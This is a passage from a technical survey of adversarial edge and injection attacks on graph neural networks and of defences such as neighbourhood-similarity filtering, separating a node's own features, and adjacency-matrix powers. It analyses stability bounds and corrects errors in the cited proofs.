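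They then compared the edges that Metattack and a projected-gradient attack added to Chameleon with the original edges. When similarity was measured on the nodes' own features (X), the cosine similarities between joined nodes had nearly the same distribution in both groups. When the features were summed over each node's neighbours (AX) or over two-step walks (A²X), the added edges joined much less similar nodes than the original edges. The same comparison also separated the two groups on Cora. The attacks therefore joined nodes with different neighbourhoods on both the homophilous graph, Cora, and the heterophilous one, Chameleon.

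Zhu and Ai also offer a theoretical explanation, but it is weaker than the measurements. For a linearised GCN, they show that one training step changes the attack loss in proportion to

−Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (δᵢ · δⱼ)

where Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the neighbourhood features of nodes i and j, and δᵢ is the error in node i's prediction, scaled by its degree. They conclude that attackers prefer pairs with a low K. But the formula describes training on a fixed graph, not the effect of a new edge. With two classes, moreover, δᵢ · δⱼ is negative for nodes of different classes, which reverses the relation for exactly the pairs that an attacker of a homophilous graph would join.

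Their defence, NSPGNN, builds two new graphs from these similarities. One links each node to the k nodes with the most similar neighbourhood features, and NSPGNN applies a low-pass filter to it. The other links each node to the k least similar nodes, and NSPGNN applies the high-pass filter I − Â, which emphasises differences. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges on Squirrel, NSPGNN reached an accuracy of 50.0%, compared with 37.5% for the best of seven competitors. Much of that lead was already present on the clean graph, where NSPGNN was ahead by 62.2% to 53.7%. On Crocodile, a third heterophilous graph, one competitor slightly outperformed it at the largest budget of the projected-gradient attack. Neither attack took NSPGNN's comparison of neighbourhoods into account.

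In these experiments, neighbourhood features helped to expose false edges, but only at low orders. With A⁵X and A¹⁰X, which cover five and ten steps, the similarities of added and original edges on Chameleon overlapped again. Zhu and Ai attribute this to oversmoothing, the loss of class information through repeated averaging, and therefore use only one and two steps.

### Does roughness reveal an attack?

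Feature similarity is a useful defence signal on homophilous graphs when attackers ignore it. Ngo and colleagues tested GNNGuard, a defence that removes or down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes. With one change per target on Cora, the six published attacks succeeded against GNNGuard in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with 26% to 33% against a GCN. The signal can fail on heterophilous graphs. When Zhu and colleagues gave Nettack a budget equal to each target's degree, GNNGuard's accuracy on the targets fell from 67.2% to 0.6% on FB100, which is heterophilous, and from 77.2% to 58.3% on Cora, which is homophilous.

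An attacker who expects a check on the whole graph's average homophily and roughness can pass it by deleting an existing heterophilous edge elsewhere for each one added at the target. In the two triangles, replacing the edge between nodes 3 and 4 with one between nodes 1 and 5 leaves h at 6/7 and the roughness at 4/7. The attacker needs twice the budget and some knowledge of the classes.

Checks on individual edges are harder to evade. Evasion has been studied most for graph injection attacks, in which the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features but leaves the existing nodes and edges alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proved that such attacks on an undefended linearised network can do at least as much harm as edge changes with the same budget. But optimising a new node's features for maximum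 damage makes the node less and less similar to its target, until a defence that discards edges between dissimilar nodes can easily disconnect it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues then added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity between the injected nodes and their neighbours. They measured similarity by comparing each node's features with the weighted sum of its neighbours' features, because an attacker does not know all the labels. On Cora, the best similarity-based defence was 85.7% accurate without an attack. Five injection attacks lowered its accuracy to 83.1–83.6% without the extra term and to 42.2–57.0% with it, below the 61.8% of an MLP.

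The extra term makes the attacks somewhat less harmful to an undefended GCN, so similarity-based defences do constrain the attacker. The most robust models in the experiment, which combined defences with techniques such as layer normalisation and training on attacked examples, still reached 75% to 79% on Cora. But the results show that harmful edges need not be conspicuous. A similarity threshold limits how dissimilar a neighbour may be, and an attacker can look for the most harmful neighbour within that limit.

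These figures do not carry over directly to structural attacks. An attacker who can only add and delete edges has to use existing nodes with their existing features, and may find no node that is both harmful and similar to the target. However, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that edge changes disturbed the distribution of similarities much less than unconstrained injection did, and still changed some predictions despite a similarity-based defence.

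Later work found inconspicuous attacks in other settings. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) also describes an injection attack that keeps similarities close to those of the clean graph. *Devil's Hand* (2025) reports the same for poisoning attacks on systems in which users add noise to their data for privacy. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attacker connected existing user accounts to a graph without trying to preserve homophily. Even so, no attacked test graph had a homophily score below the lowest among the training graphs, so a simple threshold would not have caught any of them.

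### Keeping a node's own features separate

Zhu and colleagues use their theorems to motivate a different remedy, which does not require the defender to identify false edges. A structural attack changes a node's neighbours but not its own features. The GCN averages the node's features with those of its neighbours, so the node's own share shrinks as its neighbourhood grows. Networks designed for heterophilous graphs often process the two separately and learn how much weight to give each.

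The simplest version of the layer gives the node's own features a fixed weight α and the mean of its neighbours' features the weight 1 − α. By the paper's third theorem, if h is above 1/C and α is larger than the weight the ordinary average would give the node itself, a harmful edit increases the attack loss less in this layer than in the ordinary one.

In the worked attack on a target with three neighbours, α = 0.5 gives the target, after *a* insertions, the value

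0.5 + 0.5 · (3 − a)/(3 + a)

The ordinary mean turns negative at the fifth insertion, whereas here the value is still 0.38 after five insertions and 0.13 after twenty, and it never reaches zero. The drawback is weaker protection against noise. In the earlier example with four neighbours from the right class, the error rate rises from about 1% to about 4%, because half the weight is now on one noisy measurement.

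Zhu and colleagues compared several existing networks that have this separation. GraphSAGE places a node's own representation beside the mean of its neighbours', and H2GCN does so for neighbours one and two steps away. GPR-GNN learns a weight for each power of Â, including the zeroth, which stands for the node itself. APPNP repeatedly averages predictions and mixes each node's initial prediction back in at every step. GCN-SVD, a defence without the separation, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only its dominant patterns. The table gives the accuracy on the targets in per cent, before and after Nettack poisoned the graph with as many changes per target as it had neighbours:

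| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | FB100, clean | FB100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 18.3 | 72.8 | 20.6 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 | 21.7 | 67.8 | 24.4 | 56.7 | 2.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 36.7 | 70.6 | 31.7 | 60.0 | 33.9 |
| H2GCN | 82.8 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 27.2 | 60.6 | 27.8 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 36.7 |
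| GCN-SVD | 75.6 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 28.9 | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.2 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| MLP, no edges | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 |

GraphSAGE and H2GCN roughly doubled the GCN's accuracy under attack on Cora without losing accuracy on the clean graph. APPNP gained the most, 40 points, but much of that gain came from setting α = 0.9, which gave neighbours a weight of only 10% at each step. This brought APPNP close to an MLP and lowered its clean accuracy on Cora. GPR-GNN, which learns its own weights for the powers of Â, gained very little. A separate term for the node itself is evidently not enough if training on the poisoned graph gives that term too little weight.

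No network that relies on the separation alone matched the MLP on these three graphs. Combining it with the low-rank approximation worked better. GraphSAGE-SVD beat GCN-SVD by 18 points on Cora and FB100 and by 39 on Citeseer, and it was the only model in the table to exceed the MLP on an attacked graph. The averages come from three sets of 60 targets and vary by several points, so small differences are unreliable.

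A variation of GCN-SVD gives more direct evidence that the weight on a node's own features matters. Adding the self-loops after the low-rank approximation instead of before it leaves them with a larger weight and changes little else. On Citeseer, with a rank-50 approximation, this raised accuracy by 7 points on the clean graph and by 19 points under attack.

The separation also helped against Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 32.0%, while GraphSAGE reached 54.7% and H2GCN 57.8% under attack. CPGNN, which starts from predictions based on each node's own features and learns how often the classes connect, reached 74.6%. The MLP, which ignores the edges, reached 64.6%, so CPGNN still benefited from the edges even though the attacker had altered many of them.

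Both attacks optimised their changes against a surrogate model without the separation, so part of the measured gain may come from the mismatch between surrogate and victim. The third theorem does not depend on such a mismatch, but it covers only a single edit and a linear model. The separation limits how much false neighbours can contribute, but it leaves the altered edges in the graph, and the network still uses them when it takes information from neighbours.

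## Do powers of the adjacency matrix smooth an attack away?

Yang and colleagues propose to weaken the attacker's edges with powers of Â, which average over nodes several steps away. They support this with three theoretical claims. First, the eigenvalues of Â lie between −1 and 1, so taking powers shrinks all frequency components except the most extreme ones. Second, the two-hop graph, which uses Â² in place of Â, is smoother than the original. Third, an attack can change only a small fraction of the longer paths. The first claim is correct but supports less than they infer from it. The second rests on a miscount, and longer paths are usually more likely than shorter ones to contain a false edge.

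### What the eigenvalue bound proves

Yang and colleagues state the bound, their Theorem 1, for the matrix Ã, for which it is false. A triangle with self-loops gives a 3 × 3 table of ones, which has an eigenvalue of 3. Their proof, however, is about the normalised matrix Â, and there it works. For any vector u of length 1,

uᵀ(I − Â)u = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Ãᵢⱼ (uᵢ/√d̃ᵢ − uⱼ/√d̃ⱼ)²

The right-hand side is at least 0, and it is at most 2 because (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The graph frequencies μ therefore lie between 0 and 2. The eigenvalues λ = 1 − μ of Â then lie between −1 and 1, so |λᵏ| ≤ |λ| for every k ≥ 1.

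This extends the earlier result for a single averaging step to every power, so ÂᵏX has no more total roughness than X on the same graph. Roughness here includes the adjustment for degree, without which the result can fail. For example, if all six nodes of the two triangles have the feature 1, the plain roughness is zero. Multiplying by Â once changes the feature to 1.08 at the two nodes where the triangles meet and to 0.96 at the other four, so the plain roughness rises.

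The result is of limited use to a defender because it concerns roughness on the graph that the filter uses. If that graph contains false edges, smoothing also makes the nodes joined by those edges more similar. Lower total roughness is also not a benefit in itself. Multiplying every feature by 0.1 lowers it by 99% but leaves the classification problem unchanged. The benefit depends on how much each component shrinks relative to the others.

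Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a similar objection to much of the literature on graph filters. They accept that GCNs favour smooth signals but argue that a bound on the eigenvalues does not establish this, because "low-pass" describes how an operator scales each component. Âᵏ scales the component at frequency μ by (1 − μ)ᵏ, so it is not strictly a low-pass filter.

### Even powers, odd powers and self-loops

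Like the factor for Â, those for higher powers grow again in absolute value above μ = 1:

| Frequency μ | Factor for Â | Factor for Â² | Factor for Â³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 1.9 | −0.90 | 0.81 | −0.73 |

*DeloopSGNN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes high powers as filters that suppress the middle of the spectrum and keep both ends. It notes that GCN-SVD has a similar effect, because a low-rank approximation keeps the components with the largest |1 − μ|.

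Even powers make all factors positive or zero, while odd powers reverse the sign of every component above μ = 1. In the extreme case, two joined nodes without self-loops have features +1 and −1. Each multiplication by the normalised adjacency matrix swaps these features, so they never become more alike. With self-loops, one multiplication sets both to zero.

The effect of self-loops is visible on real networks. In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) removed the ReLU from the GCN, leaving a fixed filter Âᵏ followed by logistic regression. They proved that self-loops lower the largest frequency, which fell from about 2 to about 1.5 on the citation networks. When they varied k from 2 to 10, accuracy dropped noticeably at odd powers without self-loops but not with them.

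NT and Maehara strengthened the theorem by showing that heavier self-loops lower every frequency except zero. They also warned against making them too heavy, because all frequencies then end up close to zero and the filter can no longer separate useful components from noise.

Self-loops help less on dense graphs. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) derives that if every node has d neighbours, self-loops multiply each frequency by d/(d + 1). A frequency of 2 falls to 1.6 for d = 4, the average degree in Cora, but only to 1.93 for d = 27, the average in Polblogs. Few real graphs have frequencies that close to 2, so Âᵏ is low-pass in practice for most of them.

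### Is the two-hop graph smoother?

To show that the two-hop graph is smoother, Yang and colleagues compare two Laplacians:

L = D̃ − Ã and L₂ = D̃ − ÃD̃⁻¹Ã

where D̃ is the diagonal matrix of the degrees d̃ᵢ = dᵢ + 1. Their Corollary 1 claims that tr(XᵀLX) is larger than tr(XᵀL₂X) when X is the identity matrix, and their proof puts the difference at Σᵢ 1/dᵢ.

The difference is zero for every graph. Both Laplacians contain D̃, which cancels, so the difference depends only on the traces of Ã and ÃD̃⁻¹Ã. The trace of Ã is N, one for each self-loop. The trace of ÃD̃⁻¹Ã is the sum of (Ã²)ᵢᵢ/d̃ᵢ over all nodes, where (Ã²)ᵢᵢ is the number of two-step walks from node i back to itself. There are dᵢ + 1 such walks, one to each neighbour and back and one that uses the self-loop twice. Since d̃ᵢ is also dᵢ + 1, every node contributes exactly 1, and the total is again N. The error in the proof is that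 it counts the self-loop in the numerator but divides by dᵢ instead of dᵢ + 1.

For a graph of two joined nodes, L and L₂ are the same matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Both traces are 2, so their difference is 0, but the formula in the proof gives a difference of 2.

A correct inequality between traces would not settle the question anyway. With the identity matrix as X, the trace gives equal weight to every direction in feature space, but the information about class on a homophilous graph is mainly at low frequencies. It is more informative to compare the graphs one component at a time. After the adjustment for degree, a component with eigenvalue λ has roughness 1 − λ per unit of squared length on the original graph. On the two-hop graph it has

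1 − λ² = (1 − λ)(1 + λ)

A component is therefore rougher on the two-hop graph whenever λ is strictly between 0 and 1, and smoother only when λ is between −1 and 0. At λ = 0.8, the roughness rises from 0.2 on the original graph to 0.36 on the two-hop graph. At λ = −0.2, it falls from 1.2 to 0.96. For the component of the two triangles that nearly matches the class pattern, the roughness rises from 0.14 to 0.26.

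Homophily also shows, more directly, that nodes two steps apart are less alike than neighbours. Suppose there are two classes and 80% of every node's neighbours share its class. A two-step walk ends in the class where it started if both steps stay within a class or both cross between classes. This has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.8 for a single step.

So applying Â² to the features makes them smoother, but using Â² as the graph connects nodes that are less similar. The method of Yang and colleagues learns a new adjacency matrix and pulls it towards the powers of Â. The smoothing effect of Â² on features does not show that the learned matrix should resemble it.

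### Counting the walks that cross a false edge

Yang and colleagues support their claim about longer paths with intuition and do not count the paths. Powers of the adjacency matrix count walks, which, unlike paths, may visit the same node more than once.

The count is simple for a graph in which each of n nodes has d neighbours. There are ndᵏ walks of k steps. If an attacker adds one edge, a walk can cross it at any of its k steps and in either direction, and has about d choices at each of the other k − 1 steps. This gives about 2kdᵏ⁻¹ new walks, and their number relative to the original walks is

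2kdᵏ⁻¹ / (ndᵏ) = 2k/(nd)

For a graph with as many nodes as Cora and d = 4, this fraction is 0.018% for single steps, 0.037% for two-step walks and 0.055% for three-step walks. It is small only because one edge is a small part of a large graph, and it grows in proportion to k.

With a realistic attack budget, the share of walks that cross a false edge is no longer small. If every node has ten neighbours and two of them are false, a walk avoids the false edges with probability 0.8 at each step. The share that crosses at least one is then 20% for one step, 36% for two and 49% for three.

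Unequal degrees can reverse this. A two-step walk is determined by its middle node and a choice of neighbour on each side, so a graph has Σd² of them, where the sum runs over all nodes. Adding an edge between nodes u and v creates 2(dᵤ + dᵥ + 1) more. The new edge's share of the two-step walks, divided by its share of the one-step walks, is therefore

(dᵤ + dᵥ + 1) · Σd / Σd²

When all degrees are equal, this is slightly more than 2. It falls below 1 only if dᵤ + dᵥ + 1 is smaller than Σd²/Σd, which requires low-degree endpoints in a graph with very unequal degrees.

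In a network of 1,000 nodes, where 990 have three neighbours and ten have a hundred, Σd²/Σd is about 27. If a false edge joins two nodes of degree 3, its share of the two-step walks is 7/27, or about a quarter, of its share of the edges. If one endpoint is a hub instead, the ratio is 104/27, or nearly four. Low-degree endpoints are realistic, since almost all the neighbours that Nettack added in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues had a degree of 1 or 2.

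But this dilution arises largely because counting all walks equally gives full weight to the huge number of two-step walks that the hubs create elsewhere in the network. Powers of Â divide the weight of each walk by the degrees of the nodes it passes through, much as in a random walk that picks a neighbour at random at each step. In the long run, such a random walk crosses every edge equally often, whatever the degrees. If a fraction s of the edges is false, k steps cross ks false edges on average, and the chance of crossing at least one cannot fall as k grows.

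A better version of the argument concerns the entry for the false pair itself. Nodes of the same class often have neighbours in common, and a false edge usually joins nodes that have none. In the two triangles, suppose the attacker added the edge between nodes 3 and 4. Its entry in Ã is 1, the same as for any genuine edge. In Ã², its entry is 2, while every genuine edge has 3, because the third node of the triangle provides an additional walk. The second power therefore makes the false edge stand out a little.

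Ã² also creates new links between the triangles. Nodes 1 and 2 now have walks to node 4, and nodes 5 and 6 have walks to node 3. Walks between the triangles rise from 2 out of 20 (10%) in Ã to 12 out of 68 (18%) in Ã². A defence that uses Ã² to decide which edges to trust could benefit from the false edge's lower relative weight, but a filter that averages over all the entries takes in the larger share of walks between the triangles.

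Shared neighbours are also less reliable evidence when there are many false edges, because false edges can form short cycles with one another. Li, Wu and colleagues altered Cora, Citeseer and a network of photographic products with Metattack and a projected-gradient attack, and found that the number of short cycles grew with the attack budget.

### The worked attack after two rounds of averaging

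In the worked attack on a target with three neighbours, inserting four more at −1 leaves the target at exactly 0 after one round of plain averaging.

The second round averages the values that the nodes have after the first, so it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours. Suppose the original neighbours are otherwise surrounded by nodes with +1 and so remain at +1. Each inserted neighbour had m neighbours of its own class before the attack. Its first average includes itself, those m nodes and the target:

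(−1 − m + 1) / (m + 2) = −m/(m + 2)

With m = 3, this is −0.6. The target's value after the second round is the average of its own 0, three values of +1 and four of −0.6:

(0 + 3 − 2.4) / 8 = 0.075

The second round has moved the target back to the correct side. With m = 9, however, the inserted neighbours are at −0.82 after the first round, and the target ends at −0.034. The tie comes at m = 6:

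| Own-class neighbours of each inserted node | Inserted node after one round | Target after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.208 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.075 |
| 6 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.82 | −0.034 |
| Very many | −1 | −0.125 |

After one round of plain averaging, the inserted nodes' other neighbours make no difference to the target. After two rounds they decide its class. An attacker who knows that the defence uses two steps can therefore choose well-connected nodes. (With the degree-weighted average of a GCN, such nodes also count for less in the target's sum, so the best choice is a compromise.)

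The improvement at m = 3 comes from walks that return to the target. The target's value of +1 enters the inserted neighbours' averages in the first round and returns to the target in the second. If the inserted neighbours did not include the target in their averages, they would remain at −1, and the target would end at −0.125. The same averaging makes the inserted neighbours' values worse, moving them from −1 to −0.6.

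Smoothing averages features along every edge, including any the attacker added. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that averaging over many steps dilutes a weak attack but spreads a strong one through the graph. They offer this interpretation, without proof, to explain why Â¹² and GCN-SVD both failed against Metattack on Cora.

### Oversmoothing

If two steps are not enough, a defender might try more, but oversmoothing limits this. Li, Han and Wu (2018) described the problem in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* and proved that repeated averaging over neighbours makes all nodes in a connected component converge to the same value. With Â instead of a plain mean, the nodes converge to values proportional to the square root of their degrees. Only the frequency component at μ = 0 remains, and it contains no information about class beyond that in the degrees.

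A single false edge can change this limit. If no edge connects the two triangles, they are separate components, and their features stay at +1 and −1 after any number of multiplications by Â. If an attacker adds the edge between nodes 3 and 4, the damage grows with every power, because the part of the features that nearly matches the class pattern keeps only 86% of its size at each multiplication. This leaves 22% after ten multiplications and 5% after twenty.

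Shrinking alone need not cause errors, since a classifier can still read the class from the sign of a very small number. It does so when the difference between the classes shrinks faster than the noise. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the two effects in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*. They studied random graphs with two equally large classes, in which an edge appears with probability p between nodes of the same class and q between nodes of different classes. Each round of averaging multiplies the difference between the class means by about

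(p − q)/(p + q)

which equals 2h − 1 if h is the expected share of neighbours from the same class. The variance of the noise falls quickly at first but can never fall below 1/N of its original value. Averaging reduces noise by bringing in new nodes, and once the walks have reached the whole graph there are no new nodes to bring in.

This formula makes it possible to see how an attack changes the best number of steps. Suppose every node has ten neighbours, eight of them from its own class, and features of ±1 plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker replaces one same-class neighbour of every node with one from the other class. That takes flips amounting to 20% of the edges, within the usual range for attacks on a whole graph. If the graph is large and has few short cycles, averaging over the neighbours gives these error rates:

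| Rounds | Noise | Class mean, clean | Errors, clean | Class mean, attacked | Errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 2.9% | 0.40 | 10.3% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.5% | 0.16 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 16.8% |

All three rounds help on the clean graph, but on the attacked graph the second round already does harm, and after the third the classifier is worse than one that ignores the edges. The second round reduces the noise to 44% of its previous level, while the difference between the classes falls to 60% on the clean graph and 40% on the attacked one. The effect of lost homophily compounds with each round, so an attack reduces the number of rounds that can be applied before they do harm.

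The example spreads the attack evenly over all nodes. An attack on a few targets leaves most of the graph intact, and further steps can then help or harm, as they did in the worked attack.

NT and Maehara's error bound supports the same conclusion. After k multiplications, the bias is at most proportional to √(kε), where ε is the highest frequency in the true features, while the noise term shrinks as k grows. The error bound is therefore smallest at some k, and smoothing beyond that point increases it. False edges between dissimilar nodes tend to raise ε. If an attack doubles ε, k steps on the attacked graph have the same bound on the bias as 2k steps on the clean one.

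Researchers disagree about how soon oversmoothing sets in. Wu, Chen and colleagues showed that, for a graph with N nodes, the best number of steps grows at most in proportion to log N / log log N, which increases very slowly with N. They give about eight steps for a million nodes as an illustration, but this figure uses base-10 logarithms (natural logarithms give about five) and leaves out an unknown constant, so it is not a forecast.

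In small experiments, smoothing reaches its limit after a few layers. Li, Han and Wu passed a social network of 34 karate club members through untrained GCNs with one to five layers. Two layers separated the two classes fairly well, but the classes mixed with three or more. On Cora, trained GCNs reached 70.8% accuracy with one layer and 79.8% with two, so the second round of averaging still helped there. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on the clean citation networks stayed fairly stable up to Â¹⁰.

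Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, argue that researchers have blamed averaging for a separate problem, the collapse of node representations towards zero. They passed features through 128-layer networks and removed one operation at a time. Averaging alone made node representations alike only slowly, whereas weight matrices and ReLU drove them towards zero within a few layers, even without averaging. Residual connections and batch normalisation, which are standard remedies in deep learning, allowed them to train networks with up to 1,024 layers.

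This is good evidence that averaging is not the main reason deep GCNs fail to train, but it is less informative about powers of Â as a defence. A fixed filter has no weights or ReLU between its steps, so it cannot collapse in the way Park and colleagues describe, but it can still mix classes in the way Wu, Chen and colleagues describe. The measurements also track how similar nodes become on clean graphs, not how much class information survives when some edges are false.

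The two bodies of research also interpret falling roughness in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues treat it as a sign that the filter is removing the attack. Researchers who study oversmoothing call total roughness the Dirichlet energy and treat its approach to zero as a loss of information, as Guetta and Hasson (2025) explain in their comment on an earlier proof of that result. A defender therefore cannot tell from a fall in roughness alone whether the filter is removing the attack or losing information.

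A network can use more steps without losing the target's own information by mixing the original features back in after every round, as APPNP does with its predictions. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that this makes accuracy less sensitive to the number of steps, because it slows the mixing of the classes. But it also slows the removal of noise, and such networks still performed best with few steps. Yang and colleagues also note that larger k leads to oversmoothing, and they recommend k = 2 or 3.

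## How stability depends on a filter's order and shape

A stability bound is an upper limit on how much a filter's output can change when someone changes the graph's edges. It holds for every possible set of features, so it does not depend on the graph being homophilous. For high powers of Â, one of the two main families of such bounds grows in proportion to the power, while the other shrinks.

### Low-pass filters and slowly changing filters

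A filter's stability depends on how steeply its frequency response changes, because a steep response turns a small shift in frequency into a large change in output. Even a low-pass filter that separates low from high frequencies perfectly can therefore be unstable. If a filter keeps every component below frequency 0.5 and removes every component above it, a new edge that moves a component from 0.49 to 0.51 makes the filter drop that component completely.

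A stable filter need not be low-pass. Jiang and colleagues treat I − A as the graph counterpart of a high-pass filter. If an attack changes the normalised matrix Â by E, it changes I − Â by −E, which has the same size. The high-pass filter I − Â is therefore exactly as stable as the GCN's filter Â. A network that ignores the edges is more stable than both because its response is 1 at every frequency.

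Wang, Cerviño and Ribeiro (2024), in *Generalization of Graph Neural Networks is Robust to Model Mismatch*, require both a filter's response and the slope of that response to shrink at high frequencies. They study graphs sampled from a smooth surface that differs between training and testing, not graphs under attack. In their bound, flatter filters generalise better to the changed surface but are less able to tell frequencies apart.

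### The bound for powers of Â

Let Â′ be the normalised adjacency matrix after an attack and E = Â′ − Â the change. The norm ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. For the second power,

Â′² − Â² = Â′E + EÂ

All eigenvalues of Â and Â′ lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by either matrix never makes a vector longer. Each term on the right therefore has a norm of at most ‖E‖, and the whole difference has a norm of at most 2‖E‖. For the k-th power, the same expansion has k terms, each with one factor E and k − 1 factors of Â or Â′. This gives

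‖Â′ᵏ − Âᵏ‖ ≤ k‖E‖

If Â changes by E, a filter that is a weighted sum of powers, Σ cₖÂᵏ, changes by at most Σ k|cₖ| times ‖E‖. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) proves this for any matrix whose eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

If the weights are positive and add up to one, the constant Σ kcₖ is the average number of steps the filter takes. Personalised PageRank, the filter behind APPNP, gives k steps the weight α(1 − α)ᵏ, so its constant is (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. The heat kernel has weights e⁻ᵗtᵏ/k!, so its constant is t.

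Kenlay and colleagues also prove that a filter with the response 1/(1 + aμ) has the constant a. Personalised PageRank is this filter with a = (1 − α)/α, so the two results agree. For α = 0.9, the setting at which APPNP withstood Nettack comparatively well, the constant is only 0.11.

The two triangles show how loose the bound can be. Suppose the triangles are separate at first and the attacker adds the edge between nodes 3 and 4, for which ‖E‖ = 0.34:

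| Power k | Bound on the change | Largest actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 3.45 | 0.79 |

Â² changes slightly less than Â, although its bound is twice as high. At k = 10 the bound is uninformative, since two matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2. Filters with the same constant can also change by different amounts. Â⁹ and personalised PageRank with α = 0.1 both have the constant 9, but the false edge changes Â⁹ by 0.75 and personalised PageRank by 0.57.

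A filter's output can change a lot without causing an error. With features of +1 and −1, every node keeps the correct sign at every power in the table.

### Changes in proportion to the graph

Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, reach a different conclusion by assuming a different kind of change. They first prove an absolute bound, much like the one above, whose constant depends on the steepest slope of the frequency response. They object that absolute changes take no account of local structure, so a weakly connected part of the graph can change as much as a densely connected one. Their alternative is the relative perturbation

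S′ = S + ES + SE

where S is any matrix that represents the graph. Here E is a multiplier, and its norm measures the change relative to S.

Let S be the Laplacian I − Â and E a multiple of the identity, (ε/2)I. Then S′ = (1 + ε)S, and a component at frequency μ shifts by εμ, which changes the filter's response h by about ε · μ|h′(μ)|. The relevant constant is therefore the maximum of |μh′(μ)|, not the maximum slope. A filter can be arbitrarily steep near frequency 0, where components hardly move, but it has to be flat at high frequencies. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (2021) gives the same reason for preferring a flat response at large eigenvalues, where changes to the graph have a larger effect.

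High powers of Â have this shape. The response (1 − μ)ᵏ falls with slope k at frequency 0 and then flattens out. Between frequencies 0 and 1, |μh′(μ)| is highest at μ = 1/k, where it equals (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹. This is 1 for k = 1 and approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. The two constants rank the filters very differently:

| Filter | Response | Absolute constant | Relative constant, μ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
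| No graph | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I − Â | μ | 1 | 1 |
| Â | 1 − μ | 1 | 1 |
| Â² | (1 − μ)² | 2 | 0.50 |
| Â³ | (1 − μ)³ | 3 | 0.44 |
| Â¹⁰ | (1 − μ)¹⁰ | 10 | 0.39 |
| PageRank, α = 0.2 | 1/(1 + 4μ) | 4 | 0.25 |
| PageRank, α = 0.1 | 1/(1 + 9μ) | 9 | 0.25 |
| Heat kernel, t = 5 | e^(−5μ) | 5 | 0.37 |

The values in the last column depend on leaving out frequencies above 1. If the frequencies reach 1.5, as in the citation networks with self-loops, the relative constant is 1.5 for both Â and Â², 1.1 for Â³ and 0.47 for Â⁵. If they reached 2, the constant for Âᵏ would be 2k, which rises with the power again.

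The result also depends on the choice of S, which Gama and colleagues allow to be either an adjacency matrix or a Laplacian. If S is Â, the filter Âᵏ has the response λᵏ, and |λh′(λ)| = k|λ|ᵏ reaches k at λ = 1. The relative constant is then k, the same as the absolute constant. High powers look stable only if the attack barely changes the lowest frequencies.

### Which model fits an inserted edge?

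An edge between two classes does not leave the lowest frequencies where they were. The clearest case is again the two separate triangles. Their Laplacian L has two independent vectors v at frequency 0, one for each triangle. For any such v, Lv = 0, so a relative perturbation gives

vᵀL′v = vᵀLv + vᵀELv + vᵀLEv = 0

A relative perturbation would keep both vectors at frequency 0. But an edge joining the triangles leaves only one independent vector at frequency 0, so no matrix E, however large, can describe this insertion as a relative perturbation.

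If some edges already connect the classes, E may exist but need not be small. For a vector v of length 1 at frequency μ,

vᵀL′v = μ(1 + 2vᵀEv)

In the two triangles joined by one edge, the vector v that nearly matches the classes has μ = 0.14. Adding a second edge, between nodes 1 and 5, raises vᵀL′v to 0.33, so ‖E‖ must be at least 0.69. Gama and colleagues' bound is a first-order approximation that drops terms in ‖E‖², so it is of little use for a change this large.

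A homophilous graph has, by definition, few edges between classes, so the edge the attacker changes is a large change relative to them. The absolute model therefore fits structural attacks better. It is still pessimistic because it allows every matrix E of a given norm, including many that no set of edge changes could produce.

Gama and colleagues designed the relative model to study errors in estimating a graph and graphs that vary over time, "instead of crafted attacks". *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) likewise says stability matters because engineers usually train on an estimated graph. A relative perturbation is a natural way to describe the error if every estimated weight is off by a few per cent.

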